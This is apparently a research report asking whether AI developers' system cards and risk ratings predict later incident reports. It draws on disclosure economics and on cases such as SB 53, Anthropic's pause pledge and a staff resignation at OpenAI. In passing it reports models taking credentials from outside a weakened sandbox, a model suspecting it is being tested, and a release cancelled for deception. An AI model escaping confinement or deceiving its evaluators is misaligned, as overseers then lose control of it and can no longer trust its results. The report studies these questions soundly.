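# Whether AI developers' pre-release safety statements predict later incident reports

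## The question and what would answer it

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes an account of the model's safety, covering the tests it ran, the safeguards it added, and how dangerous it judges the model to be. Some of these models later appear in incident reports, which are public or official records of AI systems that caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted without authorisation. A researcher could compare the two sets of documents to check whether the models that developers described as safer went on to have fewer incidents. The comparison would show whether safety statements help outsiders forecast incidents or can be ignored for that purpose.

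### System cards, risk ratings and incident reports

Most of these statements appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, safeguards and risk judgements. System cards developed from the model card, a short standard form that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for describing a trained model's purpose, performance and limits. Meta published prototype "AI System Cards" in 2022 because a product such as Instagram's feed includes more than a single model, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 became an early example for general-purpose systems (Samadi, 2026, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). Google DeepMind often calls its version a model card, even when it contains much the same information as a system card.

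A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. It covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability and behaviour as an autonomous agent, among other topics. Some of its results are unfavourable. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), hallucinations, mental health and whether the models obey restrictions.

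Developers write the cards for their own products and decide whether and when to publish them. Tom's Guide described safety reports that came out months after launch or never (*OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, May 2025). *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child abuse imagery, audited 14 popular image and video generators and found no public card for several of the most widely deployed, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine.

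A risk rating summarizes the evidence in a card as a word or a level, but ratings do not all measure the same thing. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) to be "low". Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall after safeguards because its highest-scoring category, persuasion, was medium. In November 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage the commentator Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That rating describes what the model is capable of, not how likely harm is once the safeguards are on.

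One example of a reported incident is from November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as one of its opening examples. The two best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, gather such cases mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The EU's code of practice also asks its signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Many incidents are never reported at all. Definitions of an incident usually include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), for example, count events that "did or could have caused harm" in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose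 AI*.

An incident report can help test a developer's safety statement only if it identifies the release involved, because each statement covers one model released on one date. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports give the exact model version and a link to its system card. If a report mentions only "the chatbot", researchers have to guess which system card to compare it with.

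### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about system cards tend to run four questions together:

1. Was the statement true when the developer made it?
2. If it was a promise, did the developer keep it?
3. Does it predict incidents?
4. Does making it reduce incidents?

This report is about whether AI developers' pre-release safety statements predict later incident reports. Related questions each have their own evidence, which people easily mistake for an answer to this one.

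The closest thing to a large check of whether the statements are true measured how well they were supported. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project, and found 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%, though an unsupported claim may still be true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, and credited five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) with reporting safety evaluations. On prevention, Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

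None of this settles whether a statement predicts incidents, because any combination of answers is possible. An accurate claim about a model can be a poor predictor of incidents if most of them have causes outside the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found that harm occurred most often alongside failures of deployment context, governance and misuse, and less often alongside defects in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the related point that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

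False safety statements can still predict incident reports. If every developer understated its risks by half, every statement would be wrong, but a reader could still rank the releases correctly from safest to most dangerous and use that ranking to forecast incident reports.

Safeguards can make a good warning look wrong by preventing the incident it predicted. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and then applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. If those safeguards work and no incident follows, that outcome will count against the warning as a predictor, even though the warning may have served its purpose.

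### What makes a statement informative

A statement is informative if it should change a reader's estimate of the chance of an incident. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It compares how often developers make the statement about releases that stay free of incidents with how often they make it about releases that do not:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | no incident) ÷ P(statement | incident)

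The vertical bar means "given". By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of no incident before reading the statement by this ratio gives the odds after reading it.

Suppose developers release 200 models and call 120 of them "low risk", and 40 of the 200 have an incident over the following year.

| Developer's rating | Incident | No incident | Releases | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | 15 | 105 | 120 | 12.5% |
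| Anything else | 25 | 55 | 80 | 31.25% |
| All | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

Developers said "low risk" about 105 of the 160 releases without an incident, or 65.6%, and about 15 of the 40 with one, or 37.5%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Someone who knows only that a model is one of the 200 should put the odds of no incident at 160 to 40, or 4:1. On learning that the developer called it low risk, the same person should move to 4 × 1.75, or 7:1, which is just the 105 and the 15 in the top row. As a probability, the chance of no incident goes from 80% to 87.5%. That is a real gain and not a huge one: one "low risk" release in eight still has an incident. (With real data there would also be sampling error to worry about.)

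The second row counts any other rating as a warning. Developers gave warnings for 34.4% of the releases without an incident and 62.5% of those with one. The ratio is 0.55, which lowers the odds of no incident from 4:1 to 2.2:1. A ratio below 1 is as useful as one above 1, and inverting it makes the two comparable. The inverse of 0.55 is about 1.82, so in this example the warning moves the odds slightly more than the reassurance does. Scoring developers only on whether their reassurances hold up would therefore be a mistake.

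A statement can be true and still have a ratio of exactly 1, which means it doesn't help predict incidents. Suppose developers call all 200 models "low risk", meaning that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and no catastrophe happens. Nothing contradicts the statement, but developers made it about 100% of the releases without an incident and 100% of the releases with one. The ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who started at odds of 4:1 stays there.

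For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found a section on risks in 64,116 of them. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and 52,983 were the site's default template, left unfilled. Text repeated across so many models cannot distinguish those that later cause incidents from those that don't.

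Frontier developers write their own text, but the headline rating can stay the same from one release to the next. Anthropic assessed the risk as low for Opus 5.5 in September and again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rating therefore can't be used to distinguish the two releases, though two is a small sample and both ratings may well be correct. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi tentatively agrees with the November rating, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have changed a different judgement in the same card, on biological weapons.

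Only the parts of safety statements that vary can help predict incident reports. One such part may be the results of a test that Anthropic ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the roughly 1,800 tasks could be solved only by breaking out of it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures differ enough that they could help predict incident reports, but it is uncertain whether they do. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

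Warnings can likewise lose their predictive value. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so it cannot help anyone choose between them, whereas its "High" rating for AI self-improvement applies only to Astra. Allmendinger and colleagues report that cybersecurity warnings in corporate filings were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

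### What the public already knew

The ratio of 1.75 is right only for a reader who knows nothing else about a release, and hardly any reader is in that position. On launch day the public knows who made the model, what it can do, how its predecessor behaved and what kind of access it will have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for the two models, presents Astra as the choice for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and lists prices and benchmark scores. A reader could reasonably guess which model will get the riskier jobs without opening the system card.

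Everybody knew at launch that 112 of the models in the same 200 invented releases could only chat, and that the other 88 could also operate a computer on the user's behalf.

| Kind of model | Developer's rating | Releases | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | "Low risk" | 96 | 6 | 6.25% |
| Chat only | Anything else | 16 | 1 | 6.25% |
| Operates a computer | "Low risk" | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
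| Operates a computer | Anything else | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |

The totals are the same as in the first table, with 15 incidents among the 120 "low risk" releases and 25 among the 80 others. But within each kind of model, the incident rate is the same whatever the rating, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for a reader who knows the kind of model. The rating seemed predictive because developers tended to say "low risk" about chat models, which have fewer incidents, and the kind of model was already public.

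The test therefore has to compare two forecasts, one from what the public knew on the release date and one from the same knowledge plus the developer's statement. In the formula, both probabilities become conditional on the public knowledge K:

likelihood ratio given K = P(statement | no incident, K) ÷ P(statement | incident, K)

The reason to pay attention to safety statements is that developers have run tests and seen results that outsiders have not, though they also have reasons to shade what they report. If the statements convey that private knowledge, using them should improve on the public forecast. This test could seem unfair to developers, since a rating that agrees with common knowledge is not a bad rating and may help a hurried customer who reads nothing else. Deciding what belongs in K takes judgement, and a researcher should do it before looking at the incidents.

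### Has anyone run the test?

No published study appears to link a large sample of developers' safety statements to later incidents, release by release, though several come close. This is based on searches of preprints and the wider web as of November 2026.

The closest study is by Allmendinger and colleagues, who gathered 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where companies must disclose the risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and in 852 cases (44.8%) it had.

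That percentage corresponds to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the statement was present when an incident occurred. The numerator is missing because the sample contains no cases without an incident. If companies also disclosed 44.8% of the risks that never led to an incident, the filings would be worthless as predictors, and there would be no way to tell from these data. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to see how many matches would arise by chance. The real data showed prior disclosure for 62% of system failures, compared with 54% after shuffling. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the figures were 1% and 29%. The filings therefore track some kinds of harm better than others, but this compares incidents only with other incidents.

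The study also analyzes data by company rather than by release, and it excludes firms that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Other work compares the topics of developers' documents with those of incident reports. Rao and colleagues compared the risks named in model cards with the harms in the AI Incident Database and found that malicious use made up 4% of the developers' mentions and 22% of the recorded harms. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared 320 incidents with the vulnerability-disclosure policies of 47 AI vendors. Such comparisons can show that developers as a group focus on the wrong risks, but not whether the developer that warned about fraud was the one whose model fraudsters used.

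*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives separate forecasts for four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and these proved informative about what happened after release. But the forecasts are of the rate of undesired behaviour in ordinary use, and most undesired behaviour never leads to an incident report.

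## Why developers make safety claims and when to believe them

When a developer releases a model, it knows more about the model than anyone outside the company and has a stake in what outsiders conclude. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers, managers and financial analysts as the informed party. Their theories differ mainly in whether the informed party can exaggerate without penalty, can exaggerate but faces a penalty, or cannot exaggerate at all. Each assumption implies a different pattern in the data on safety statements and incidents.

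### When exaggeration is free

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, that the receiver cannot check and that binds the sender to nothing. A sentence such as "we judge the risk to be low" comes close, at least when outsiders cannot inspect the judgement behind it. One might expect such talk to be worthless. However, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that it can carry some information if the sender and the receiver want roughly the same thing. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired them. The theorem itself stands.)

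In a version of their game with an AI developer as the sender, a model's true safety is a number *s* between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *s*. The developer sends a message, and the public then chooses a number *a*, its level of trust in the model. The public wants its trust to match the model's safety, so it loses (*a* − *s*)² when the two differ. The developer wants trust to exceed safety by a small amount *b*, called its bias, so it loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

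The public cannot rely on exact reports in this game. If *b* is 0.05 and the public takes reports at face value, a developer whose model has safety 0.50 will report 0.55. The public can anticipate this and subtract 0.05, but then the developer has a reason to add more. Vague messages avoid this problem. A developer who can only report "dangerous" or "safe" cannot exaggerate slightly, and falsely reporting "safe" may make the public trust the model more than even the developer wants.

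The range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into intervals, with one message for each. When the public hears a message, it sets its trust at the midpoint of that interval. A developer whose model sits exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or the boundary would move. If the interval below the boundary has length L and the one above has length M, their midpoints are *s* − L/2 and *s* + M/2, and the point halfway between them is *s* + (M − L)/4. The developer is indifferent only if this point equals the trust it wants, *s* + *b*, so M = L + 4*b*, which means each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

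With *b* = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one before it. Three intervals of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 add up to 1 if L is 2/15. The boundaries are then at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Message | Safety of the models covered | Share of models | Public's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 2/15 | 13% | 1/15 |
| "Middling" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 33% | 3/10 |
| "Safe" | 7/15 to 1 | 53% | 11/15 |

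A fourth message is impossible because the shortest interval would need a length of −0.05. "Safe" is the vaguest of the three messages and covers even some models of slightly below-average safety. "Dangerous" covers only a narrow group.

A larger bias leaves room for fewer messages. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition that *j* messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). This limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At *b* = 1/5, two messages are possible, and "safe" covers the top 90% of models. When *b* is 1/4 or more, the developer's statements convey no information, which economists call babbling. Measured by variance, the public's uncertainty about *s* falls by 81% with the three messages at *b* = 1/20 and by 27% with the two at *b* = 1/5.

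Suppose the chance of an incident falls in a straight line from 40% for the least safe model to zero for the safest, so that the average is 20%, as in the invented releases discussed earlier. With *b* = 1/20, incidents follow 11% of the "safe" releases, 28% of the "middling" ones and 37% of the "dangerous" ones. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1 for "safe" and 0.42 for "dangerous", or about 2.4 when inverted. Cheap talk with a modest bias should therefore produce only a few ratings. Most releases should get the most favourable one, and the rare warnings should move the odds slightly more than the reassurances do.

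Finding no link would be harder to interpret, because babbling is possible at any level of bias. If the public ignores ratings, developers have no reason to choose them carefully, and the public is then right to ignore them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same game to test the honesty of language models, notes that a sender who uses fewer messages than the maximum may simply be in a less informative equilibrium, whereas cheap talk rules out conveying many more than the maximum. If fine gradations in system cards do predict incidents, either developers' bias is very small or something besides cheap talk is keeping their statements accurate.

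The most doubtful assumption is that the developer wants only slightly more trust than its model deserves. In the game, a company with a very dangerous model wants the public to be careful with it, since a disaster would hurt the company too. That seems plausible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but less so for a flaw that harms scattered users who never trace the harm back to the developer. If developers wanted as much trust as possible for every model, they would always send the most reassuring message, and the public would learn nothing from it.

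### When developers can hide results but not fake them

Some claims in a system card are more credible than claims that no one can check. If a developer publishes a refusal rate, outsiders with access to the model can run a similar test and might discover that the figure was invented. The theory of verifiable disclosure makes a stronger assumption, that a sender can withhold a result but cannot falsify it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the consequences in 1981, and economists call the main one unraveling.

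Suppose developers score their models from 0 to 1 on a test that anyone could repeat, with all scores equally likely. The public at first assumes that a silent developer's model has the average score, 0.5, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Only developers with scores below 0.5 then stay silent, so the public lowers its estimate for them to 0.25, which gives everyone above 0.25 a reason to publish too. This repeats until every developer except the one with the worst model has published without any law requiring it, and the public assumes that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

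If AI developers were in this position, releases without published results would have the most incidents for a given amount of use. Among releases with published results, those with better scores would have fewer incidents for the same amount of use.

Sellers in real markets often stay silent, though, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as a central question. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two standard explanations in one framework. One is that disclosure is expensive, because verification takes money and competitors, regulators or litigants may use the information. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, developers scoring below 0.2 stay silent, and the public assumes that a silent developer scores 0.1, the average of that group.

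The other explanation is that a silent developer may have no result to publish. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and outsiders cannot tell which half. A developer with a bad score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. If all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely, every tested developer scoring below about 0.41 stays silent. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad score than the unraveling argument requires.

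This second explanation fits AI developers well, because outsiders rarely have a full list of the tests a company ran. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first replied that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the new version was safe to launch. Outsiders cannot check a claim about unpublished tests, so this assurance is also cheap talk.

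Unraveling also requires the audience to agree on what a good result is. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent even if disclosure is free. A model's refusal rate could be such an attribute. A school might want a model that refuses often, while a security researcher might avoid it because it turns down legitimate work.

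Still, Bertomeu and colleagues show that firms may publish despite the cost of disclosure if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because the public would otherwise suspect the worst. A missing result should therefore still count as weak evidence of danger, and a researcher who excluded releases without system cards would lose that evidence.

### When lying has a price

Most false statements are possible to make but have some downside for the speaker. Kartik's (2008) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this downside to Crawford and Sobel's game and makes it grow with the size of the lie. The downside might be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying a record, or simply a dislike of lying.

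As a result, nearly every sender inflates its claims, and the receiver knows this and discounts them. If receivers routinely subtract 0.1, a developer that truthfully reports a safety of 0.4 is treated as a 0.3. It has to exaggerate to be understood correctly, and it suffers the consequences of exaggerating even though it deceives no one.

Developers who exaggerate their models' safety can't claim more than the highest rating, so the developers of the safest models all claim it and readers can't tell them apart. Readers can still distinguish between less safe models by their developers' claims. When developers have more to lose by lying, fewer claim the highest rating and statements move closer to the truth. If they have almost nothing to lose, more of them claim it and the exaggeration becomes extreme.

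Costly-lying theory predicts that graded statements about less safe models will track later incidents, but that the top rating won't show which of the models that share it are safer. Cheap-talk theory also predicts a broad top category, so data from a single period may not distinguish the two theories, but a change in penalties could. If a new law raises the penalties for lying, costly-lying theory predicts that statements will become less favorable and forecast incidents better. Neither change should follow a law that leaves those penalties the same.

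People who lie risk losing a good reputation. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose employers also do business with the companies under review. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, but they also gain from being known for accuracy, and the stronger that reward, the less they inflate. For a false safety claim to damage an AI developer's reputation in a similar way, an incident has to become public, somebody has to connect it with the earlier statement, and customers have to care. That could easily happen with jailbreaks or hallucinations, which users run into every day. But a claim that catastrophe is unlikely will almost never be followed by an event that could embarrass the developer. If reputation keeps developers accurate, their statements should predict common and visible failures better than rare ones.

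The penalty may also be tied to something other than the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who are penalized for departing from a private standard, such as an analyst's valuation model. Even a small penalty can make reports far more informative than cheap talk, although the reports become heavily inflated. But if the standard is noisy, stricter compliance with it can pass the noise on to the public.

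AI developers mostly judge their models against frameworks they wrote themselves, so Bertomeu's game may describe them better than Kartik's. Two companies can each apply their own definition of "High" risk scrupulously and still mean different things by it. If their definitions differ, ratings should be more reliable for comparing one developer's releases than for comparing releases from different developers. A developer may also fail to hold to its own standard. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

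Bertomeu also finds that using a verbal label and a number together can inform the public better than using either alone, if the two sides' interests differ moderately. System cards already do this when they pair a word such as "low" with test results.

### Reasons to reassure and reasons to warn

The theories don't establish the size or direction of the bias, and neither is obvious for AI developers. The most obvious reasons for developers to offer reassurance are commercial. Customers are more likely to give a model access to their files and accounts if they think it is safe. Investors want products that can be sold without interruption, and a company planning a share offering has an extra reason to keep bad news out of the months before it. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and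 Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers who fund frontier models will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company that began with safety as its main concern comes under pressure to behave like any other.

Employees have described the same pressure. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, he complained that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

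A developer can also gain by warning. A company that named a risk in advance is in a better position if someone later sues it for hiding that risk. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for an employer that takes the dangers seriously. Warnings can strengthen the case for regulation that binds competitors too. Gallagher writes that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and suggested that the law would make every company describe how it evaluates and reduces risk. A frightening rating can also be good publicity. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it also told potential customers that the model is very good at finding weaknesses in software.

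These motives are hard to measure, but they affect what a researcher should expect to see. If the developer wants *less* trust than the model deserves, the table for *b* = 1/20 reverses. "Dangerous" becomes the vague message that covers 53% of models, and "safe" becomes the rare and precise one. The distribution of ratings could therefore offer a clue to the direction of the bias. If developers warn about nearly every model, their occasional reassurances deserve more attention.

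The bias can also differ between claims in a single document. A developer may want to overstate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work, because this makes the product seem powerful and firmly under control. A score that combines the two claims could hide both exaggerations, since the first makes the model sound more dangerous and the second makes it sound safer. This is a reason to record claims about capabilities and safeguards separately.

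### What a false statement can cost

The most direct legal penalty comes from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. (An error is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the statement.) It also bars large developers from misdescribing their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

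That exception protects honest mistakes, as it should if developers are to publish forecasts at all. A developer that wrongly called a model low-risk has broken no law if the judgement was reasonable when it was made, so an incident alone doesn't prove a violation. A false test result would be much harder to defend than an optimistic description, so the law deters lying about specific facts more than slanting a judgement. Developers may respond by writing more vaguely. Kartik considers this case in an extension of his game, where senders can avoid the penalty for lying by being vague or saying nothing.

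Another weakness is that the penalty is small. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and Anthropic's revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, both from early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in less than half an hour. A company may still lose more than the fine, because a public finding that it misled people about catastrophic risk would probably also hurt it with customers and regulators.

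SB 53 also covers only catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most reported AI incidents are far smaller, and the relevant laws for those are older and more general. Consumer-protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationally in the United States, forbids deceptive claims about a product. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Even before any penalty, an investigation can make exaggeration riskier if officials obtain internal test results and compare them with what the company published. Securities law forbids materially false statements to investors, and a publicly traded company has many more investors who could sue than a private one does.

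Legal exposure also depends on which document a claim appears in. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, calls it much thinner than the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy because it defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which had no legal force. If penalties are what make statements reliable, the framework should be more trustworthy than the policy on the points it covers.

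### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to put specified safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. In February 2026, the company removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy.

Gallagher reports two reasons given by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He considered the pressure real but did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under it.

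Karnofsky's reason resembles the bias in Crawford and Sobel's game. Under the old policy, an unfavourable rating could force Anthropic to stop work while its competitors carried on, so the company had a strong interest in a favourable one. Removing that consequence reduces this interest. If his account is right, Anthropic's capability ratings since February 2026 could be more informative than the earlier ones, even though the policy is weaker.

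On the other hand, a promise to pause is expensive to keep, so a company that makes one and keeps it gives outsiders some evidence of its intentions. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a stated commitment to ethical behaviour is such evidence only if it reliably accompanies the behaviour. She adds that easy signals require little change in conduct, while demanding ones may be incompatible with commercial success. Anthropic's pledge ran into this conflict with commercial success. Without the pledge, the company's statements about its future conduct bind it less, and readers have less reason to rely on them.

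Both arguments can be right, because they concern different statements. Capability ratings may have become more candid while promises about future conduct became less binding. Either way, a researcher should not assume that Anthropic's statements before and after February 2026 mean the same thing.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company, and on 3 October *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

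Robinson wrote that OpenAI was hurrying from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, according to Mint. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. But as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe.

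OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that the company said it was tightening security in its research and testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Less than a week before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The cancellation gives the reply some support, and it is stronger evidence than the statement alone because giving up a release is expensive.

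Robinson, too, has interests in the matter. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak out. But he gave up a senior job to do so, and some former colleagues took him seriously. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism, that AI companies have not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct".

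Robinson complained about how much care OpenAI took with its launches. In the widely quoted passages, he doesn't accuse the company of publishing a false safety report, and a report can accurately describe a careless process. His account is therefore better evidence about the pressure on developers than about whether readers can trust what they publish.

After the essay appeared, Miles Brundage and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the idea, objected that companies use it to justify shipping products with flaws they already know about. Roon answered that it had been a massive success because it is how the industry learns what is dangerous. The more incidents come from flaws that developers knew about and described at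 launch, the better system cards should predict them. Even a perfectly honest card would omit flaws that only real use could reveal.

### Candour or selection

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. Zvi reads OpenAI's system card for Astra as strong evidence that things at the company were going badly wrong, though he still thinks publishing such reports is good. The argument for believing these admissions more than boasts is that a company biased towards reassurance has little reason to invent bad news about itself. Companies in other industries also disclose bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in managers' voluntary earnings forecasts, although classic theories of disclosure would rule them out.

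The opposing view is that the developer still chooses what to test, what to publish and when. Gallagher objects that the developer, which has the most to gain from a release, also defines "safe enough" and decides whether the model meets that definition. A company might admit to a flaw because outsiders were about to discover it, or because the admission makes the rest of the document more believable. A bad result for one model can also make another look much better, as Mythos 5's did for the newer Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's sandbox test.

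An unflattering result in a system card could come from a candid developer or from one that selects which results to publish, so quoting one rarely settles the argument. The subjects a card omits are more useful evidence. If developers are candid, little should go wrong in those subjects, whereas if they are selective, incidents should cluster in the subjects they tested without publishing the results. Outsiders usually cannot tell which omitted subjects were tested, so a complete list of the tests a developer ran, even without the results, would make the omissions much easier to interpret.

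## Turning safety statements into data

To test any of these predictions, a researcher needs a table with one row for each claim about each release, but system cards aren't organized that way. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 is about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200, according to Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. The researcher has to decide which documents to include, what counts as a claim and what to record about each claim. There is no accepted standard for making these decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even professional auditors of these systems lack agreed criteria detailed enough to use.

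### Choosing and saving the documents

The researcher should start from a list of releases that includes those with no safety document and those beyond each company's best-known model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on their flagship models, which suited promises about the most advanced systems. But a cheaper model may have more users, and so more chances to cause an incident.

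For each release, the researcher collects what the developer had published about the model's safety by release day, usually the system card, the launch post and any framework the card relies on. Khuu and colleagues found that the GPT-5 card's claims about dangerous capabilities rested on definitions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a coder needs both documents to work out what a rating means. The researcher excludes news reports and leaks, though the public may already have known what they contained.

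Developers revise these documents, so the researcher has to save the version that was public on release day. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) gives several examples. Anthropic updated its February 2026 risk report on 26 May, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework went through four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The February report downloaded today may contain sentences that were not in the original, and any sentence added after an incident will look like a prediction of it. For past releases, a web archive may have the original. Where no copy from release day survives, the researcher should mark the release and check whether the result changes without it.

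### Splitting a card into claims

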